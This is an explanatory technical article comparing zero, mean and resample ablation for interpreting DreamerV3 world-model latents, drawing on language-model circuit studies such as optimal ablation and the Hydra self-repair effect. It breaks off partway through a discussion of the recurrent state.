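# Zero, mean and resample ablation of world-model latents

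## What is a world-model latent, and what does it mean to ablate part of it?

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how an environment will change, given what an agent has seen and which actions it takes. Many world models compress each observation into a list of numbers, called the latent, and predict the next latent from the current one. An agent can then practise inside the model's predictions instead of in the real environment. When it acts in the real environment, it can choose its actions based on the latent rather than the raw observation.

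To explain why such an agent turned left, a researcher can therefore look inside the latent. Part of the latent may track an object's position without the agent using that information. To find out whether the agent uses it, the researcher overwrites that part with another value and checks whether the behaviour changes. This is called ablation, and the replacement value is called the baseline. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of transformers (the networks behind language models), notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output and lists three common replacements: zero, the component's average, and a value taken from another input. A world model has no null value either, and two researchers who use different baselines can reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

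### The latent in DreamerV3

The usual example is DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from reward by trial and error. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. Newer world models exist, but DreamerV3 is still a standard subject for intervention experiments. For example, in *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edit it alongside DIAMOND, which generates images by diffusion, and STORM, which runs a transformer over a history of latents.

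DreamerV3's latent has two parts. One is the recurrent state $h_t$, a memory vector that the model carries from step to step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action, $z_{t-1}$ is the other part of the previous latent, and $f$ is a gated recurrent unit, a network that mixes old memory with new input. Given the same three inputs, $f$ always returns the same $h_t$. The current observation $x_t$ is not one of those inputs, so $h_t$ contains only information from earlier steps.

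The current observation enters through the stochastic code $z_t$, which the model samples from a distribution called the posterior:

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

A separate network guesses the same code from memory alone. Its distribution is the prior:

$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

Since DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), $z_t$ has been a set of categorical variables, each written as a one-hot vector (a single 1 among zeros). Replacing such a vector with zeros or an average normally breaks this format. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one part of the latent as deterministic memory and the other as stochastic uncertainty.

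Several smaller networks take the pair $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$ as input. The decoder reconstructs the observation, the reward head predicts the reward, and the continue head predicts whether the episode goes on. The actor outputs a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. During play, DreamerV3 samples each action from the actor without searching through possible futures first. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, classifies agents that do search before each move under decision-time planning.

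The prior lets the model produce a rollout, a sequence of latents generated without new observations. At each step, the model draws $\hat{z}_t$ from the prior instead of the posterior, the actor picks an action, and the model computes the next $h$. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) defines rollouts for world models generally as the ordinary recursion with the prior in place of the encoder. Its scheme also covers models built quite differently from Dreamer, such as IRIS, which turns images into discrete tokens and predicts the tokens with a transformer.

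### Which latents each part meets in training

In DreamerV3, there are at least two distributions that an edited latent could be on or off, though people often use "on-distribution" and "off-distribution" as if there were only one.

DreamerV3 trains its world model on sequences drawn from a buffer of past observations and actions. It computes posterior codes from the recorded observations and feeds them to $f$, so the dynamics train on posterior latents. The decoder, reward head and continue head learn from the same latents.

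Training brings the prior and posterior closer together with two loss terms. One, with weight 1, moves the prior towards the posterior. The other, with weight 0.1, moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the codes easier to predict. Both terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They have no effect once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so training can leave some difference between the prior and posterior.

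DreamerV3 stores latents in the replay buffer while it collects data and uses them to initialise the model on replayed sequences (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, preprint). It then writes the fresh latents from training back into the buffer. A training sequence can therefore begin in the middle of an episode, with a recurrent state that already contains information from earlier steps.

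The actor, by contrast, learns from imagined latents, and the critic mostly does too. To generate them, the world model starts from a latent from replayed experience and produces a rollout with a prediction horizon of 16 steps, with the actor choosing the actions. The critic also receives a loss on the replayed sequences, with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the imagined ones.

The actor's input changes again at deployment. During training, the codes in every latent after the first of each rollout came from the prior, but during play the codes come from the posterior, which is computed from real observations. This works to the extent that the prior imitates the posterior well. A latent can therefore be within the training distribution of one part of the system and outside that of another. For example, the actor trained on latents from deep inside imagined rollouts, while the losses used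 to train $f$ covered only latents built from recorded observations.

### Overwriting part of a latent

Intervening on a latent means overwriting a chosen part of it at a chosen time and letting everything downstream recompute. In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of language models, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write this in the notation of causal inference as $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$. This sets the variable $Z$ to $z'$ regardless of what its usual inputs would have produced. Challagundla and colleagues apply the idea to world models, where the intervention must also specify the time step.

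Which later computations an edit affects depends on the part of the latent the researcher overwrites. Overwriting $z_t$ leaves the memory $h_t$ unchanged, because the model has already computed it, but the edit changes the actor's input and, through $f$, the next recurrent state. Overwriting $h_t$ also changes the input to the prior and the posterior, so the model has to draw $z_t$ again before the actor chooses an action. Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) follow this order in *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, where they adjust DreamerV3's $h_t$ at decision time to try to improve play, recompute $z_t$ from the encoder, and then compute the action. Keeping the old $z_t$ would be a different experiment, because it depends on the old $h_t$ and may still carry the information the researcher meant to remove.

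A researcher also has to decide how long to keep editing. While an edit to a language model processing one fixed prompt alters one computation, a world model uses each prediction as an input to the next, so an edit can grow, fade or turn into something else long after the researcher stops editing. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds a single perturbation to a recurrent state of 192 numbers, then lets the model run alone for 12 steps. Yao and colleagues change DreamerV3's prior logits (the raw scores behind the category probabilities) once, keep the recurrent state, and let the model run for eight more steps.

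DreamerV3 samples both its codes and its actions, so two runs from the same latent can diverge even without an edit. Yao and colleagues therefore give the edited and unedited branches the same random noise and the same actions, so that the edit is the only difference between them. Sharing the noise makes sense in any such experiment, but sharing the actions does not when the experiment measures which actions the agent chooses.

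### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose an agent in a maze starts by passing a gem, which lies either to the left or to the right. It then walks down a corridor where it can't see the gem, and comes to a fork. To take the correct turn, it must remember which side the gem was on. Suppose one unit of $h$ stores this as 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right. (A real network would probably spread it over many units.) Suppose also that the actor turns right with probability 95% when the unit is above 0.5, and 5% otherwise.

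In the run under study, the gem is on the right, so the unit's value is 0.8. The researcher has a reference dataset $D$ of other runs, recorded at the same fork. The gem is on the right in three quarters of them.

$A$ is the part under ablation, $A(x)$ is its value in run $x$, and $\tilde{a}$ is the baseline. The definitions of the three ablations below are adapted from McGrath and colleagues. Li and Janson (2024) give nearly the same definitions in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

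Zero ablation overwrites the part with zeros:

$$\tilde{a} = 0$$

Zero ablation changes the unit in the maze from 0.8 to 0. It needs no dataset and takes one line of code. But, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out for language models, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. In the maze, zero is on the "left" side of the actor's threshold and below any value the unit takes in either case.

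Mean ablation overwrites the part with its average over the reference dataset:

$$\tilde{a} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\,[A(x')]$$

For the gem unit this is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The value depends on $D$. If gems were on the right in only a quarter of the reference runs, it would be 0.35, which is on the other side of the threshold.

Resample ablation overwrites the part with the value it took in another run, drawn from the dataset:

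$$\tilde{a} = A(x'), \quad x' \sim D$$

The donor run supplies the value, and the recipient run receives it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call them source and destination and describe two passes. The first runs the model on the donor's input and saves the activations. The second runs it on the recipient's input and overwrites the selected activations with the saved ones. In the maze, the unit becomes 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the draw. A single draw is noisy, so researchers repeat the experiment with many donors. McGrath and colleagues used 15 for each prompt. They also stress that mean ablation writes in the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many separate activations. The two methods can give very different results in a nonlinear network.

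A researcher can also choose the donor deliberately, for example by copying the value from a run in which the gem lay on the left into the run in which it lay on the right. Many papers call this an interchange intervention. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports a similar experiment on networks that turn camera images and a spoken-style instruction into robot movements. It copies activations from a run with the instruction to pick up a banana into a run with the instruction to pick up an apple, with the two objects' positions swapped. The effect is the fraction of the way that the robot's path moves towards a reference path, which is the path the robot takes in the original scene when the instruction names the other object.

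For the maze agent, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Intervention | Value in the gem unit | Chance of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 95% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 5% |
| Mean ablation | 0.65 | 95% |
| Resample ablation, random donors | 0.8 or 0.2 | 72.5% on average |
| Resample ablation, donor with the gem on the left | 0.2 | 5% |

By construction, this unit determines which way the agent turns. Yet mean ablation shows no effect, so a researcher who used only that method would conclude that the agent ignores the gem's side. Zero ablation shows a large effect, but partly by luck, because if the network had used 0.2 for right and 0.8 for left, setting the unit to zero would have left the agent turning right as before. Resampling from random donors shows a modest effect, because three in four donors have the same value as the recipient. Only the chosen donor clearly shows that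 the unit controls the turn, and the researcher chose it because they already suspected what the unit encoded.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt a model. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts misleading information through the new value. A spoofed model may treat the input as if it were a different one, as when the maze agent turns left for a gem on the right. The new value may also be inconsistent with the values around it, which leads to later computations unlike any in training. Resampling can still cause this inconsistency. The donor's 0.2 is a normal value, but the resulting latent is a hybrid state that combines it with the recipient's memory and code, and perhaps no run ever contained that combination.

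Any baseline raises two questions. The first is whether it leaves a latent that the model was trained to handle and, if so, which of the model's several training distributions that latent resembles. The second is how the choice of baseline changes what the researcher concludes about the agent. The answers were easy to check in the maze because the mechanism was known in advance, but they are harder to check in a trained DreamerV3, where the mechanism is what the researcher is trying to discover.

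## What have experiments on language models shown about the three baselines?

Most of the evidence about baselines comes from language models. A language model takes a prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit. A transformer computes the logits in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information between positions in the prompt, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, and the model computes the logits from the final sum. An ablation usually overwrites what one head or MLP adds.

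Many of the experiments use a task called indirect object identification. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the next word should be "Mary", and GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, usually gets this right. Researchers look for the circuit, the subset of components and connections that produces this answer, and test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. If the rest is irrelevant, the model should still answer "Mary", but whether it does depends heavily on the baseline.

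### What each baseline removes

An activation carries several kinds of information. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", where the model's activations reflect that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zero ablation removes all the information a component held, so a drop in performance may have nothing to do with the landmark. Resampling from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while resampling from the Italian translation changes the language but keeps the landmark.

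Mean ablation is also selective. The mean activation over many English sentences about landmarks still encodes that the text is in English and concerns a location, but not which landmark it describes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the general rule that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant.

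One example uses Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The program computes what fraction of the characters so far were "x". The only information it uses from one of the network's connections is the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation puts the same information back and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation removes that information, and the program fails. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

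Earlier work tested three automatic circuit-finding algorithms against the correct circuit under zero ablation, and none fully recovered it. But all three used or approximated resample ablation, and this mismatch made them look worse than they were. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the correct circuit under resample ablation, after adapting two of them to work on connections, all three scored perfectly.

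The same could happen with a world model. If every run in the reference dataset comes from one maze, the part of the latent that stores the maze's layout barely varies. Mean and resample ablation would then make that part look irrelevant, even if the agent relies on it heavily.

Another problem with zero ablation, McGrath and colleagues note, is that it is typically out of distribution for networks trained without layer dropout or stochastic depth. These techniques randomly switch off whole layers during training, which exposes later layers to missing contributions. Without that exposure, a zero can disturb later layers simply because it is unusual. Resample ablation avoids this problem for the inserted value itself, which occurred naturally in another run. It is also more likely to preserve quirks such as the few unusually large activations in big language models, though the result still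 combines two runs.

### The donor decides what a resample tests

Two experiments reported as "resample ablation" on the flower sentence can differ greatly, depending on the donor. If the donor has new names but the same grammar, the effect shows where the model stores the names. If the donor only changes the order in which the names first appear, the indirect object stays the same but its position changes. A donor with three different names also disturbs any component that detects a repeated name, because no name repeats. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring what a component tracks, and a wide range of donors when confirming a hypothesis about a whole circuit.

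A donor can also insert misleading information in place of what it removes. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they resampled the whole model, accuracy fell to 0%, because the model now had information about a donor athlete who played a different sport from the recipient. This is the same spoofing as in the maze, on a larger scale.

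Li and Janson would also say that this donor does not remove all information about the recipient. They use the term "total ablation" only for replacements that are statistically independent of the input. A donor chosen to have a different sport doesn't qualify, because the donor's sport can't be the correct answer. Replacing the latent with zero, the mean or the value from a randomly drawn donor does count as total ablation.

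Researchers have also tried to create donors automatically. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues, studying where GPT models store facts, added random noise to the model's representation of the subject words. Li and Janson repeated this on GPT-2-XL with noise three times the normal standard deviation. The model's probability for the correct answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3%, compared with 8.7% when they replaced the subject with a constant. In 2023, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared noise with resampling and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that the model could still recover the right answer when the noise was only slightly weaker than in the original work. Partly for this reason, researchers now rarely use noise.

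Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses the dependence on the donor to test a hypothesis about the model. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the researcher first states what each component does, which implies that certain swaps should not change the output. If a component only detects whether a number is even, for example, replacing its value for one even number with its value for another should make no difference. The procedure makes such swaps at random, both inside and outside the circuit, and a change in the output counts against the hypothesis. In the maze from earlier, if a unit stores only the gem's side, swapping its value between two runs with the gem on the right should never change the turn.

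This is a stricter test than checking whether an ablation lowers performance, since researchers have to specify in advance which donors matter. It also takes a lot of compute, because the full version treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Average activation and average effect

As McGrath and colleagues warn, mean and resample ablation can disagree even on the same dataset. A little notation shows how. Let $g(a)$ be the damage when a component is fixed at the value $a$, averaged over inputs $x$ from the dataset $D$:

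$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big[\mathcal{L}(M_{A=a}(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the original model's output, $M_{A=a}(x)$ is the output with the component $A$ fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. The two ablations then report

$$\text{mean: } g\big(\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[A(x')]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{resample: } \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[g(A(x'))\big]$$

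Suppose a component takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, the model outputs that value directly, and the loss is the squared error. The mean is 0, so mean ablation is always off by 1 and its loss is 1. With resample ablation, the random donor's value is right half the time, with a loss of 0, and off by 2 half the time, with a loss of 4, so the average loss is 2. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss under resample ablation is at least as large as the loss under mean ablation whenever $g$ is convex (curves upwards).

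Now suppose a later layer squares the component's value before using it. The square is 1 whether the value is 1 or −1, so resampling has no effect. Mean ablation sets the value to 0, which the later layer never normally receives, and this changes the output. The change is an artefact, because the sign that mean ablation removed was irrelevant to the later layer.

A trained network can contain both situations, so there is no general rule for which ablation will look more damaging. In most of the language-model experiments, resampling has. The noise from single draws does average out. McGrath and colleagues found that, averaged across donors, resampling removed almost all of a layer's direct contribution to the answer.

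### How far circuit scores move

In their original work on indirect object identification, Kevin Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside their proposed circuit and compared the logits of the two names. The score was

$$\frac{\text{logit of correct name} - \text{logit of wrong name, ablated model}}{\text{logit of correct name} - \text{logit of wrong name, full model}} \times 100\%$$

They obtained 87%, which suggests that the circuit accounts for most of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues then varied the method in ways that all seemed reasonable. The scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit alone favoured the wrong name, to above 100%, where it favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

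Miller and colleagues found that resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant when they overwrote a component's whole output, but not when they overwrote individual connections between components. Overwriting connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially, while ablating at every position, instead of only the positions that the circuit specified, lowered it. They also surveyed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method.

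Their explanation is that the circuit's task depends on the ablation. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation is appropriate if "the answer is a name" is part of the context. Two baselines can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

That explanation doesn't account for everything they found. The score under mean ablation rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average, which is hard to explain as a change of task. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per sentence template. The scores also varied widely between individual prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still fail on many single inputs. This is a more serious problem for work on agents than the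 disagreement between averages, because researchers often want to explain one particular decision.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from a different question: how well could the model have done without this component? Their answer is optimal ablation, which fixes the component at the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a)$$

Because $a^*$ minimizes $g$, $g(a^*)$ is no larger than $g(0)$ or $g$ at the mean. It is also no larger than the resample result, which is an average of values of $g$. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so the experiments estimate it by gradient descent on the loss, starting from the mean.

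All four methods give the model a replacement that contains no information about the current input, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from misleading content in the replacement rather than missing information. Misleading content caused most of the damage to GPT-2-small on the names task. Li and Janson also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, in which the donor is the same sentence with different random names. They consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older methods when a suitable donor exists.

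| Baseline | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of damage under this baseline (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation came from the zero value itself. Mean ablation was the least distorting of the three standard baselines, followed by resample ablation and then zero ablation. Mean and resample ablation were almost equally good at ranking components by importance, so a researcher who only wants to know which components matter most could use either. The choice between them makes a much bigger difference to estimates of how much a component matters.

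The gap was also large for whole circuits. With circuits of 1,000 connections, ablating the rest of the model gave 62% less loss under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% less than under resampling. Hand-made circuits also looked much better under optimal ablation. On the names task, a search algorithm found a circuit of the same size with only 29% less loss than the hand-made one, while under the other methods it found circuits with 84–85% less loss and fewer connections. Li and Janson take this as evidence that loss under the older baselines mostly reflected spoofing, since people had built the hand-made circuits from a detailed understanding of the model.

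Another reading is that the optimised constants may perform part of the circuit's computation when an algorithm tunes them throughout the network. Such a constant carries no information about the particular input, but it can carry a lot about the task, for example that the answer should be a name. Optimal ablation therefore gives a good lower bound on a component's importance, but it is a lenient test of whether a circuit is complete. It also does not ensure that the edited model is in a normal state, because $a^*$ need not be a value that the component ever takes.

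### Zero against mean in newer models

Newer studies often report that zero and mean ablation give similar results. In one case, this was because the mean was almost zero.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English, they took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and found the 1% of units in the residual stream that responded most differently to the two. They set these units to zero and checked whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability on new pairs. Then they repeated the experiment with mean ablation.

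The drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Kryvosheieva and colleagues link the difference to the size of the mean, which was about 0.0001 or 0.00001 in the five models with high correlations but often far from zero in GPT-2.

Their mean is also unusual because it is a single number pooled over all units in all layers, so positive and negative units cancel out. A unit that normally sits around 5 gets the same replacement as one that sits around −5. The near-perfect correlations therefore show only that replacing activations with 0.0001 has about the same effect as replacing them with 0, as expected. Ordinary mean ablation, which uses a separate average for each unit, might not agree with zero ablation.

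The control experiment is more revealing. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also ablated random units, to check that the selected ones were special:

| Ablation | Accuracy drop, selected units | Accuracy drop, random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points | 5.93 points |
| Mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 points | 2.06 points |

The effect of ablating the selected units, shown in the first column, hardly changed, so the result would look robust if a researcher reported only that column. However, the evidence that these units in particular matter became much weaker. Most of the change probably comes from GPT-2 and Gemma, since the two baselines nearly coincide in the other five models.

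*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* offers a better comparison. Its first version, from May 2026, used zero ablation to test whether a task's circuit is necessary for that task and specific to it. A later revision repeated the main experiments with mean ablation on five models and six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice questions. It replaced each ablated component's output with that component's average at each prompt position, computed over altered versions of the task's inputs.

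Necessity is the extra drop in accuracy from ablating the circuit instead of a random set of the same size, as a share of the original accuracy. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, found with one of the study's two circuit-finding methods, necessity was 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation. The specificity gap is the extra damage to a task from ablating its own circuit instead of another task's. It was 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation, so these circuits were important under both baselines but hardly specific to their tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two baselines correlated at 0.97.

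The choice of baseline mattered more for circuits made of individual neurons. With the same circuit-finding method, average necessity stayed at 0.49, but the specificity gap grew from 29.4 to 36.1 points and the correlation was lower, at 0.86. With the other method, necessity in the two Llama models fell from 0.48 and 0.49 to 0.39 and 0.36. The study's conclusions still hold because they rest on large differences averaged over many tasks, but a claim about one circuit in one model would be less secure.

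These results are milder than those of Miller and colleagues, perhaps partly because the experiments differ in design. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ablates the circuit and leaves most of the model intact, whereas Miller and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit, so baseline values fill most of the network. Neither of the newer checks includes resample ablation, so their agreement covers only zero and mean ablation.

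### Self-repair

All of these experiments assume that the damage from ablating a component reflects its importance. But later components can compensate for the ablated one, which makes an important component look dispensable. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, though the more general term is self-repair.

Researchers measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is what the layer itself contributes to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they resample the layer and let all later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation might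 also disrupt later layers.

To find out why, they recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more than it had before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, their combined effect restored about 70% of the lost logit.

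A toy model with output $y = x + f(x, u)$ illustrates the principle. Here $u$ is the input, $x$ is a component that normally equals $u$, and $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged, even though $x$ produced the entire output before the ablation.

Wang and colleagues had already seen backup heads in GPT-2-small and suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, caused them. McGrath and colleagues used a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that still work when this happens.

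No choice of baseline prevents self-repair. McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation throughout, so even natural values trigger it, and their experiments don't show whether zero or mean ablation would trigger more or less. A partial remedy is to run the experiment in reverse. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, replacing one with its value from a wrong-answer run changes nothing, because the other still works. But copying the correct value of either component into the wrong-answer run restores the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this direction for redundant components. It works badly when the answer needs both components at once, and the ordinary direction is better then.

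### What changes in a recurrent model

Each of these experiments measures the result of a single forward pass, from the prompt to the logits. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so an ablation cannot change the computation in earlier layers or in the ablated component itself. McGrath and colleagues rely on this to separate the damage done by the ablation from the repair done by later layers.

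In a recurrent model, a unit of $h_t$ helps to determine the same unit of $h_{t+1}$. One can still draw the model as a one-way graph, with a separate copy of every unit for each time step, and the $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ notation still applies. But the number of copies that the researcher overwrites now affects whether the model can recover. If DreamerV3 loses the position of a visible object for one step, the posterior can recover it from the next observation. This resembles self-repair, but the missing information comes from the environment. The maze agent in its corridor can't recover the gem's position this way, because the gem is out of sight. Overwriting the unit at every step would prevent the recovery, but it would also repeatedly feed the model an unusual state.

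The experiments also score only the model's immediate answer, before the output can affect later inputs. A language model feeds its own tokens back in when it writes a longer text. An agent's action enters the next recurrent state and also changes what the agent sees next. If an ablation makes the maze agent turn left, it enters a different corridor, and a mean or donor recorded at the same time step in other runs may describe a place where the agent no longer is. Prompts built from a template avoid this mismatch because each position plays the same role in every prompt.

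McGrath and colleagues see a great advantage in studying neural networks: the researcher knows the whole causal structure and can read every variable in it. When a model's actions affect its later inputs, the environment becomes part of that structure, and the researcher may not be able to see how the environment works internally.

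## What does each baseline put into a recurrent latent?

DreamerV3 builds its latent in stages, first the recurrent state $h$, then the logits, then the code $z$ drawn from them. A researcher can overwrite any of these, and the same baseline can have very different effects at each stage. Zero is an ordinary value in $h$, but setting a variable's code to zeros leaves it with no category, and setting its logits to zero makes every category equally likely.

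### The sampled code

DreamerV2 used 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each. DreamerV3 also uses 32 variables at every model size, but Hafner and colleagues vary the number of classes from 16 in the smallest model to 96 in the largest. *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a guide to the PyTorch version, calls the sampled one-hot vectors "hard categorical states" and says both the prior and the posterior produce them. With 32 variables, a valid code contains exactly 32 ones.

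For example, a variable might have three classes, which occur in 70%, 20% and 10% of the reference dataset. In the run under study, the variable is in the first class, so its vector is (1, 0, 0). Before this vector enters the memory network $f$, the model multiplies it by learned weights, so each class contributes its own list of numbers. The first number in the list might be 4 for the first class, 1 for the second and −2 for the third.

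| Edit | Vector written | Contribution to $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Zero the code | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Mean of the code | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 2.8 |
| Code from a random donor | One of the three valid vectors | 4, 1 or −2 (2.8 on average) |
| Zero the logits, then draw | One of the three valid vectors | 4, 1 or −2 (1 on average) |

The mean is a vector of class frequencies, which hard sampling never produces. It contributes 2.8, the same as the random donors do on average, but the individual classes contribute 4, 1 and −2. Because $f$ is nonlinear, its response to 2.8 can differ from its average response to the donors. The language-model experiments showed the same gap between the effect of the average activation and the average effect.

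Usually no mixture of the three classes gives zero across the whole list of numbers, even though zero lies between −2 and 4 here. The mean, by contrast, is a mixture of the three classes. Zeroing removes a contribution that was always present in some form while the later weights were being trained.

Zeroing only some coordinates creates another problem. WorldModelLens, the interpretability tool from Challagundla and colleagues, defines ablation as writing zeros to a chosen subset of coordinates, which a researcher can select with an expression such as `z[0:10]`. If the software stores the code as one long list, as PyTorch's version does, those ten coordinates cover less than a third of a single 32-class variable. The edit removes the variable's class if its 1 is among those ten coordinates, and otherwise changes nothing. An average over many time steps would then mix broken codes with untouched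 ones, so it makes more sense to ablate whole variables.

The same tool draws categorical codes with a Gumbel-softmax relaxation, a smooth approximation to picking one class. Unless the software rounds it, the result is a vector of fractions that is close to one-hot only at low temperatures. The unedited run may therefore contain invalid codes too, so it is worth checking before attributing them to an ablation.

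Gaussian codes are lists of real numbers, so none of this applies to them. Zero and the mean are both possible values, though they may be unusual.

A donor's code has the right format, but its classes may be unlikely in the recipient's situation. DreamerV3 is trained on some codes like this because it samples each class from a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform distribution, mainly to keep the training loss stable. With 32 variables, at least one comes from the uniform part in $1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27\%$ of latents, so training includes many codes in which a single variable has a strange class. Only about one latent in 60,000 has five or more uniform draws. This suggests that $f$ will handle one strange value better than many, even if each value is equally strange.

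### The logits behind the code

Zeroing all the logits of a variable gives every class the same probability, about 3% each with 32 classes. The 1% uniform mixture changes nothing because the distribution is already uniform. The model then draws a valid one-hot vector, but with the wrong frequencies. In the three-class example, the third class now appears a third of the time instead of a tenth. If the researcher zeroes the logits of all 32 variables, the model draws each variable's class independently, and the code becomes a random combination of classes.

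"Zero ablation of $z$" can therefore mean two edits. Putting zeros in the code always gives $f$ and the actor the same invalid input, while putting zeros in the logits gives them a valid but random one. Both edits remove everything the chosen variables contained about the current observation, so if an agent acts normally after one and fails after the other, the lost information can't explain the difference.

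Zeroing a single logit is hard to interpret because only the differences between logits matter. A network that outputs the logits (5, 3, 3) is equivalent to one that outputs (2, 0, 0), and both give the first class a probability of 79%. If a researcher sets the first logit to zero, that probability falls to 2% in the first network and 33% in the second.

Averaging logits also differs from averaging codes. Suppose the class probabilities are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) in half of the reference runs and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) in the other half. The average probabilities are (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). Averaging the logits instead gives probabilities of about (0.476, 0.476, 0.048), because it is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling to sum to 1. The third class is then almost five times as likely as it was in either half. A code drawn from the averaged logits is still valid,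 unlike an average of the codes.

With resample ablation, the difference is smaller. Copying a donor's code inserts the classes the donor had, while copying its logits and sampling again can give other classes that the donor could have had. If the donor's distribution puts nearly all its weight on one class, the two edits almost always agree.

The researcher also has to edit the right logits, because DreamerV3 has one set for the prior and another for the posterior. PyTorch's module for acting in a real environment doesn't sample from the prior, so changing the prior's logits wouldn't affect how the agent plays. Changing them does affect rollouts, which is why Yao and colleagues edit the prior's logits in their experiments on DreamerV3's predictions.

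### The recurrent state

The recurrent state consists of real numbers, so no edit breaks its format as long as the numbers stay within the range that $f$ can produce. That range follows from the gated recurrent unit. In the standard version, which PyTorch documents, the new state is

$$h_t = (1 - u_t) \odot n_t + u_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

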